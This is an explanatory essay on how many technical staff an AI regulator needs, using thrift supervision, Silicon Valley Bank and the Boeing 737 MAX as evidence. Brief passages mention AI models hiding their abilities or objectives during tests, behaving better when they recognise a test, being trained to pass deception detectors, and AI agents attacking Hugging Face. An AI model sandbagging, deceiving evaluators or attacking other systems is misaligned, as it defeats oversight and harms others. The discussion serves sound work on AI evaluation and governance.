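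*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) also used the extra attention that supervisors give the largest banks in each district. On average, the share of loans that were bad was 15 to 25 percent lower at those banks than at similar banks that were not among the largest in their own districts. The method fails if being among the largest in a district changes a bank's behaviour in other ways, such as by making its managers more cautious about their reputation.

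### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

The most convincing evidence comes from 1983, when the office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas within a few months. Thrifts were lenders that mainly made home loans. Of the 48 people in the office's supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, including the chief. Only two of those who stayed were field staff, and they had to supervise almost 500 thrifts between them.

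*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared thrifts in these states with thrifts elsewhere under the same federal rules. The two groups had followed similar trends before the move. Afterwards, the less supervised thrifts put an extra 3.5 to 5 percent of their assets into risky property lending on average, and the difference had passed 7 percent by the end of 1985. They also grew 15 to 21 percent more than the others and used accounting devices to appear better protected against losses.

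An oil and property boom in Texas at the time could have produced the same pattern, but the effect also appeared when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil. Commercial banks in the same five states had a different supervisor and showed no such increase in risk.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervisors caused about 24 additional thrift failures, which cost the thrifts' insurance fund $5.4 billion. This part is less certain because they calculated the number of failures by applying the relationship between risky lending and failure in other districts to the extra lending in these five states.

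The case may be more relevant to AI than most studies of banking, because Congress had only recently allowed thrifts to make many of these loans and few of their managers had experience with them. But it is a single, extreme event in which a regulator lost most of its supervisors, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a regulator with 100 staff gets 20 more. Kandrac and Schlusche also note that an earlier study found no relationship between the number of bank examiners and how lenient they were.

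### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor sent false readings to MCAS, new flight control software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors of that type, so it could not detect that they disagreed. On the first flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed.

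The FAA had missed the danger when it certified the aircraft. Only 25 of the 47 people it had overseeing Boeing's 1,500 certifiers were engineers or technical project managers, or one for every 60 certifiers, according to Gates (2021) in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

Boeing kept important information from these officials. ASIS International, summarising a congressional inquiry, reports that the company concealed an internal test in which a pilot found an MCAS activation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond to such a problem within four seconds. In several other cases, Boeing employees acting for the FAA had information that could have made the plane safer, but it did not reach the agency.

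The FAA did not have a complete picture of Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash, and its certification guidance handled new technology in existing aircraft designs poorly. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that these weaknesses led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the software. The inspector general also found that the FAA did not focus its oversight of Boeing on the highest risks.

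Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA, which they attributed to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. They found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's post-crash tests of pilots' reaction times. The FAA was under intense scrutiny by then, so a lack of attention can hardly explain this.

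In 2016, Boeing's certifiers outnumbered the FAA's team by 32 to one. A legislator who saw that ratio might have worried, but could not have learned from it that the 737 MAX, let alone MCAS, needed attention, because it described the FAA's oversight of Boeing in general. Doubling the FAA's team to 94 would have improved the ratio to 16 to one, but the new staff would not have seen the test that Boeing concealed. They might have had time to examine MCAS more closely themselves, so staffing probably made some difference, but they might also have spent that time on lower risks, as their colleagues did.

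### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. The expected cost to the deposit insurance fund was about $16 billion.

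Silicon Valley Bank had about three dedicated examiners until 2021, and they had too little experience of large, complex banks, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The Federal Reserve also used a computer model to recommend how many hours examiners should spend on each risk. For 2019, the recommended hours were 3,920 for the bank's loans and only 50 for liquidity, its ability to pay customers who want their money back. From 2017 to 2021, examiners gave the bank the highest possible rating for liquidity.

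Supervision became much more intensive after the bank passed $100 billion in assets and moved into a programme for larger banks. The table shows what a dashboard could have displayed, with hours converted into staff at 1,600 hours per person a year.

| Measure | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision hours | 7,919 | 6,872 | 24,719 |
| Full-time equivalents | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Bank's assets | Almost $70 billion | Over $100 billion | About $217 billion |
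| Hours per $1 billion of assets | 113 | Under 69 | 114 |
| Overall rating of the bank | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Less than satisfactory |
| Federal Reserve's rating of the local supervision programme | Effective | Strong | Strong |

The dashboard would have been useful as a warning in 2020, when hours fell while the bank grew, but by 2022 it would have looked reassuring. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that a bank 10 percent larger needs only about 6 percent more supervision to keep its risk the same. By that estimate, a bank that tripled in size would need roughly twice the hours, and supervisors had tripled them. But the bank was also becoming riskier, so even that increase may not have been enough.

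Other input measures would have given conflicting results. The team had filled 15 of its 20 approved posts at the end of 2022. Across the Federal Reserve, supervisory headcount fell by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while banks' assets grew by 37 percent. But in the month of the failure, the Federal Reserve was in the 99th percentile of US agencies for doctorates, according to Anderson-Samways and colleagues.

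### What the supervisors knew

The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they found. In November 2021, a new supervisory team told the bank that its liquidity risk management was below standard. The team considered downgrading the bank's governance but, with other officials, decided that it did not yet have enough support, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. The downgrade came in August 2022. It should normally have led to an informal enforcement agreement, but the agreement was still in draft when the bank failed nearly seven months later.

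Supervisors had meanwhile kept warning their superiors. In a December 2022 memo, they identified liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. In February 2023, staff told the Federal Reserve's governors that the bank's unrealised losses on its investments had reached 110 percent of its capital in autumn 2022.

Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No formal policy required this. GAO also found that supervisors failed to escalate their concerns, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness called the Federal Reserve's account selective and incomplete, and said it glossed over who had made decisions and why. The witness had been affiliated with the Bank Policy Institute, which represents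 banks.

Staffing and skills probably explain much of the delay in finding the problems, while the failure to act matters more for the final 16 months. The two causes are hard to separate completely, as the events of January 2023 show. Supervisors still did not propose a lower liquidity rating that month, and the inspector general found that they seemed to have ignored the high share of uninsured deposits. They knew the relevant facts but apparently did not see how quickly the bank could fail as a result.

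Counting their findings would not have revealed this. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, which might suggest an alert regulator. But judging by their titles, 13 concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, and only seven liquidity or interest rates. The larger team found more, since 22 of the 31 dated from November 2021 or later, though older findings were also more likely to have been resolved.

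Signature Bank, which failed two days later, had a different supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Staffing figures would have been a clearer warning there. Kitco's *Supervisory staff shortages come into focus in Fed, FDIC reviews* (2023) reports that the FDIC's review found shortages affecting an average of 40 percent of positions in its large-bank supervisory staff since 2020. Even so, both reviews attributed the failures mainly to the banks' poor risk management and slowness to fix known problems.

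### Four ways for oversight to fail

These cases involve four causes of failure: too few people, the wrong skills, missing information, and unwillingness or inability to act. A regulator has to avoid all four to correct a dangerous problem, so its chance of success is a product:

chance of correction = *L* × *I* × *U* × *A*

*L* is the chance that someone looks at the problem, *I* that they have the information they need, *U* that they understand it, and *A* that the regulator acts in time. Each chance after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

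Suppose *L* is 0.8, *I* is 0.9, *U* is 0.7 and *A* is 0.25. The regulator then corrects about 13 percent of dangerous problems. Hiring enough people to look at everything would raise this only to 16 percent, while doubling the chance of acting would raise it to 25 percent. If *L* were 0.1 instead, hiring would be by far the best investment.

| Cause | Boeing 737 MAX | Silicon Valley Bank | Measure that could detect it |
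|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people | 25 engineers and technical managers for a unit of 1,500 | About three dedicated examiners until 2021 | Hours per firm, vacancies, workload estimates |
| Wrong skills | Poor understanding of new software | Little experience of large banks | Skills required for each task, tests with known answers |
| Missing information | Concealed test results | A minor cause, since supervisors knew of the main risks | Checks of company files, confidential staff surveys |
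| Unwillingness or inability to act | Managers overruled technical experts | Late downgrade and unfinished agreement | Time from finding to action, records of overruled staff |

Headcounts and budgets mainly detect the first cause. They may give some sign of the second, but only if they separate staff by skill and match those skills to tasks. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were qualified to examine banks, but not one that large. Scored reviews can also miss this kind of mismatch. In 2022, reviewers at the Federal Reserve's headquarters praised the local team's "superior ability", but the reviewers also took part in decisions about the bank, which gave them a reason to think well of its supervision.

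Missing information is the hardest cause to measure, because a regulator can't count documents it doesn't know exist. An auditor could randomly select finished cases, obtain the company's complete files and check what the regulator never received. The company's employees may also know what is missing. An expert panel that later examined Boeing's safety culture used seven surveys and more than 250 interviews, according to its report on the FAA's website. Some Boeing staff who did certification work for the agency doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect people who spoke up.

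Being on site also seems to help. Slides on research from Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) report that bank examiners add information that is not public, and that their ratings are more informative when they visit or work near the bank. This would be a reason for an AI regulator to record how often evaluators can question a developer's engineers directly, as well as which models they can use.

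Unwillingness to act is easier to trace in records, because an auditor can measure the days between a serious finding and a fix or penalty, and count how often managers reject their experts' advice. Silicon Valley Bank failed 205 days after its downgrade, with no finished agreement. A legislator can use long delays to decide where to ask questions, but they don't prove that a regulator is timid, since it may lack legal powers or enough lawyers. A regulator can also do harm by acting quickly on weak evidence, so the auditor should check how often the regulator's findings turn out to be wrong.

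Failure to act may be the more common problem in banking. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. Stricter supervision made banks recognise more of their losses, sped up closures and reduced the cost of failures to the insurance fund, although it could also reduce lending. AI evaluators have much less experience of what precedes a disaster, so the second and third causes probably matter more for them than for bank supervisors.

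### Evidence for a minimum level of resources

Defenders of headcounts can accept all of this and still argue that a regulator needs enough people before anything else can work. If nobody looks at a problem, *L* is zero and so is the chance of correcting it, however good the regulator's legal powers and access are. The Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank cases don't contradict this, because regulators had at least some staff watching both companies.

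The thrifts provide good evidence for such a floor. When the supervisors resigned, federal law did not change, and most of the separate staff who examined thrifts' accounts stayed. But those examiners collected facts and had little authority to judge a thrift's loans or demand changes, which was the supervisors' job. Examinations per thrift also fell by 28 percent, and many of the remaining ones lasted only part of a day. A regulator can therefore fall below the floor while still employing plenty of people, if too few of them can act on its findings.

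New hires did not immediately have the skills of the staff they replaced. In 1984, 43 percent of the Dallas district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22 percent across all districts, according to Kandrac and Schlusche. A dashboard that counted trainees as full staff members would have shown a recovery too early.

In early 1986, the other districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners to Dallas for six weeks. Examinations that year rose to more than three times the 1985 level, and the extra risk-taking stopped. This is evidence that the loss of staff had caused the extra risk-taking, but weaker evidence than the original increase, because the collapse in oil prices at about the same time would have discouraged property lending in Texas anyway.

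None of this shows where the floor is. Before the move, the Dallas district's predecessor had about ten thrifts for each person in its supervision division, including clerks. Afterwards there were about 250 for each field supervisor. The floor could be almost anywhere between the two. In the later years of the thrift crisis, supervisors considered three thrifts each the normal maximum. The estimates by Eisenbach and colleagues can't locate the floor either, because their model assumes that the benefits of supervision change smoothly, so it couldn't reveal a sudden drop.

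For AI, the case for a floor is strongest when applied to one task at a time. An oversight body with 100 engineers but nobody who understands virology has no capacity to judge whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The evidence is much less helpful for deciding whether it needs two virologists or ten. The six weeks in Dallas suggest that such a body could fill the gap quickly by borrowing experienced people, since the 250 visitors had no previous knowledge of the thrifts they examined. But Dallas could borrow trained staff from 11 other districts, while few AI testing bodies could spare even one virologist.

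## Choosing a standard for enough capacity

The thrift crisis suggests that a regulator can have too few people, but it doesn't show how many are enough. That depends on what the regulator should be able to do. Some people want it to match the developers it oversees, or at least similar bodies abroad. Others want it to do every task in its legal mandate, or to check developers' claims about their models. An economist might say it has enough experts when one more would add little.

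### Matching the developers

A regulator that has never built a frontier model may not see how one fails. Engineers learn a lot from training runs that go wrong and fixes that don't work, but write down only part of it. Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know much more than they do. UK AISI's exercise with planted flaws gives the argument some support, because the investigators caught the second model that was hiding its abilities only after they could train the models themselves.

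All this is a much stronger reason for a regulator to know what developers know than to employ as many people as they do. Ten staff who have trained frontier models might bring most of the relevant knowledge. Matching headcount would also require the regulator to grow when developers hire for work that has little to do with safety, such as when one hires 500 engineers for a video product.

Full parity is probably out of reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect regulators to remain short of technical competence for some time, even with unlimited funding. They therefore favor concentrating that competence on a few large companies, such as those that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, instead of on every model above a technical threshold. By their count, five to ten American companies build frontier systems.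 Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that this number could grow if companies found ways to reach the frontier without enormous training runs. The EU AI Office would then have to divide its scarce resources among more companies.

### Matching peers abroad

Comparing a regulator with a foreign body is easy to explain to voters and sets a target that somebody has already reached. But the two bodies may have different jobs. For example, UK AISI has no law to enforce, while the AI Office must build cases that could hold up in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state laws and foreign rules on frontier AI share core priorities but do not fully agree.

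All the peers may also be too small. Suppose three countries have testing bodies with 40, 40 and 45 people, and each needs 100. By the peer standard, the smaller two are five people short and the largest has no gap.

### Performing every legal task

A workload estimate gives the number of staff a regulator needs to carry out its mandate. This is a sensible minimum standard, because a legislature that passes a law presumably wants it carried out. But if the law requires too little, the standard will also be too low.

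California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their approach to safety and report serious incidents. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law creates no dedicated regulatory body and spreads the work across existing ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against the law as a national model, but its criticism is fair, because California could have enough people for every task in SB 53 and still be unable to tell whether a developer's safety report is true.

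### Whether checking is cheaper than building

The usual argument against parity is that a regulator only has to check a model, which costs much less than building one. A single successful attack, such as UK AISI's on OpenAI's chatbot, is enough to show that a model's safeguards don't always hold.

The reply works well when the question is whether a model can do something, but badly when a developer claims that its model will never do something. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's behaviour can show that it has an ability, but not that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective during the tests produces the same results as a model that never had one.

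Even without any hiding, rare behaviour is expensive to rule out. If a model misbehaves in a share *q* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that a tester sees nothing wrong in *n* runs is:

chance of missing it = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The tester needs about 3/*q* runs to get this chance down to 5 percent, which means 3,000 runs for behaviour that occurs once in a thousand and three million for behaviour that occurs once in a million. At an invented price of $5 a run, those tests would cost $15,000 and $15 million. The larger test may still be worth doing for a model that performs a million tasks a day. But no number of runs is enough if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

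Looking inside the model may take fewer resources. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors used a model's internal activity to catch 95 to 99 percent of its deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the honest ones. They propose trials in which an outside verifier would repeat such work with a fixed computing budget, perhaps the equivalent of one advanced chip running for a day. The main obstacle is that outside verifiers seldom get to see a model's internal activity. This may be changing in Europe, where the AI Office has had the power to demand a model's weights since August 2026. The detectors also need more testing, since a developer could train a model to pass their checks without making it safer.

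### When checking becomes expensive

Some checks need a lot of computing power. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model. Twenty-five investigations of that size would use up CAISI's whole $10 million appropriation, leaving nothing for salaries. OpenAI supplied the access free, and the model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This is an awkward position for a checker, because METR could afford the investigation only with help from the company it was investigating.

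Checking a developer's test results can also take few resources but be nearly worthless if the developer chooses which results to submit. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests, its model fails three, and it submits only the other seven. A regulator that repeats those seven will get the same results and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Hiring more people to repeat them would not help. The regulator would have to run its own tests, which requires access to the model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that companies currently grant such access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

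Deadlines can also increase the number of staff a regulator needs. The hypothetical regulator spends ten person-years on each evaluation. If it had only 30 days with each model, the most the new US testing scheme allows, it would need about 120 people working at once, three times its technical staff. With four models a year, those people would have nothing to evaluate for about two-thirds of the time. The regulator could borrow staff for each review, or do less and accept a less certain result.

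By the end of the 30 days, the model may have changed. Ball wrote in 2025 that developers were already updating their models almost weekly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a developer's safety processes and monitoring its models continuously, instead of certifying one version on one date. This approach needs a steadier supply of staff than occasional large reviews do, but not necessarily fewer people.

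### When another expert would add little

An economist would hire experts until the next one costs more than the harm they prevent. Suppose developers' new models contain 100 serious flaws a year, and each tester finds 5 percent of the flaws that the others have missed. The share that *n* testers find is then:

share found = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Ten testers find 40 percent of the flaws, and an eleventh would add three percentage points. Forty testers find 87 percent, and one more would add about 0.6 points, or 0.6 flaws a year. If a tester costs $350,000 a year and finding a flaw prevents $1 million of harm on average, the regulator should stop at 52 testers. If it prevents $10 million, the regulator should stop at 97. Ten times the harm per flaw justifies less than twice as many testers because each added tester finds fewer new flaws than the one before.

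This standard is the most sensible of the five in principle, but nobody has good figures for it. It can also make an agency's capacity look sufficient when something else is limiting its work. While UK AISI had no access to new models, for example, another evaluator would have added almost nothing to its work on them.

### What developers must disclose or prove

The regulator needs fewer testers if the law makes developers produce the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's SB 53 does this. Because frontier companies hold much of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify what they say. The report regards the law as a first step and recommends that California strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure that the government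 receives enough information about serious incidents.

Disclosure creates some work for the state even as it saves other work. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. To have someone who understands AI available at all hours to read urgent reports, the office would need five or six people for that alone (8,760 hours in a year divided by 1,600 working hours per person).

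A regulator needs to do less testing if developers must prove their models are safe than if they must only disclose their results. Suppose a reviewer notices that a developer gave its model too few tokens in a hacking test, so the model may be more dangerous than the results suggest. If the developer only has to disclose its results, the regulator has to pay to repeat the test before it can show that anything is wrong. If the developer has to prove safety before release, the regulator can send the report back and wait. The regulator needs a reviewer good enough to notice the problem in both cases, but it needs the engineers and computers to investigate only in the first.

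Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours a federal agency that from its first day could block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Such an agency could make developers do much of the testing. But a mistaken decision could hold back a safe and useful model for months or give a dangerous one government approval. The agency would therefore need very good reviewers from the start, along with lawyers to defend their decisions.

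### Leaving the tests to private verifiers

Ball's proposal would move most of the testing out of government. A public commission would license several private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse their models. The commission would also audit the private bodies and could withdraw a negligent body's licence. Every developer that body had certified would then lose its legal protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

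Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than government agencies do. Congress also tends to underfund technical work even when both parties support it. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips with too little money and outdated computer systems. Ball does not count recruitment among the problems specific to government, because the British and American testing institutes had by most accounts hired well.

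The commission would need far fewer people than a regulator that ran every test, but they would have to be skilled enough to recognise a careless audit. Otherwise, developers would risk little by choosing a lenient body. The commission might also hesitate to withdraw a body's licence, because the penalty is so broad. If the body had certified three large developers, all three would be exposed to lawsuits, even if only one had done anything wrong. The commission would want strong evidence first, and collecting it might mean repeating some of the tests. A Congress that underfunds regulators could also underfund the commission.

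Private verification doesn't create more experts either, at least at first. If three private bodies compete, each needs its own specialists in viruses and hacking, and the commission needs a few who can judge their work. The country could then need more testers than it would with a single public body.

California adopted a weaker version of the idea in SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026. The bill came from Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the proposal. A January draft, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have set up a state AI commission. The final text, published on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency and appropriates no money for it.

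By January 2028 the agency must write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". It must consider whether a verifier's staff have "sufficient technical expertise", which is hard to judge without some expertise itself. The agency can draw on the knowledge of its working groups, but these must include engineers from competing AI companies, whose employers have an interest in the result. Verifiers may accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as it does not depend on the findings.

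SB 813 does not require developers to use a verifier, and an audit does not settle a lawsuit, so the law adds little to what California can find out about a developer that declines to take part. The state may go further. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that the governor had asked a group of experts to advise in November on whether to place evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether to define an adequate audit. A definition would make the agency's job easier, because its staff could compare an audit with a written standard instead of relying entirely on their own judgement.

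### An industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that industry pay for most of the capacity. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

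Hassabis wants substantial funding so that the body can attract excellent staff and afford large-scale tests. This could solve public testing bodies' problems with pay and computing power. But the body would initially develop its tests in consultation with the developers, and would only later have the technical capacity to write tests they hadn't seen. At first, it would therefore be least independent in designing tests, where independence matters most. Hassabis hoped to have the body running within months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That leaves little time to build a team from scratch, and the quickest way to find one would be to recruit from the developers.

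In their response, Nguyen and two colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. Two of the three had senior AI roles in the US government, at the National Security Agency and NIST. All three propose dividing the work according to who funds it. Only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while industry would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Developers would have to promise funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

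This version would probably need more people than Hassabis's. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, so it would need strong security. Nguyen and colleagues also want a small group with security clearances that would pass on intelligence about threats but not write the tests. They consider people who can test frontier models properly the scarcest resource, and recommend scholarships and stable careers to increase their number. Industry money can raise salaries quickly, but producing experienced evaluators takes longer.

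Government would need technical staff of its own under either plan. Under Hassabis's plan, federal agencies and the national laboratories would help test for national security risks. Someone in government would also have to judge whether the standards body was doing its job. If the body evaluated ten models a year with ten people on each, and the government repeated one evaluation as a check, the government would need ten evaluators for that check alone.

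### Forty technical staff against each standard

The hypothetical regulator has 40 full-time technical staff. It oversees five developers, which together release ten new models a year. One of the developers has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 100 test for dangerous abilities. The next table compares the regulator's technical staff with each standard.

A full evaluation still takes ten people one year. If developers supply good evidence, one person can review it for each model in a year, and two more can repeat a fifth of the tests. If private verifiers do the testing, the regulator assigns four people to each of three verifiers. The rows on checking claims and private verifiers include five people to investigate incidents. All the numbers are invented except the figures for UK AISI and the AI Office.

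| Standard | Technical staff needed | Result for a regulator with 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the developer's technical staff | 2,000 | 1,960 short |
| Match the developer's own safety testers | 100 | 60 short |
| Match UK AISI | At least 100 | At least 60 short |
| Match the AI Office's safety unit | 36 to about 40 | No gap |
| Perform every legal task in the earlier workload estimate | 55 | 15 short |
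| Check claims, with good evidence from developers | 35 | 5 to spare |
| Check claims, with a full evaluation of every model | 105 | 65 short |
| Hire until the next tester isn't worth the cost, at $1 million per flaw | 52 | 12 short |
| The same, at $10 million per flaw | 97 | 57 short |
| Supervise private verifiers | 17 | 23 to spare |

The regulator can accurately describe itself as 1,960 people short or as having 23 to spare. The second figure leaves out the 100 people the private verifiers would need to evaluate all ten models. It also depends on every developer agreeing to take part, which neither Ball's proposal nor SB 813 requires.

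For a regulator with legal powers, the ability to check claims is probably the best standard, because it comes closest to what a legislator wants to know. It also depends the most on developers' honesty. If the developers' evidence is good, the regulator has five people to spare. But if one developer's results don't hold up when the regulator repeats them, the regulator has to finish the evaluation itself, which takes another eight people for a year and leaves it three people short.
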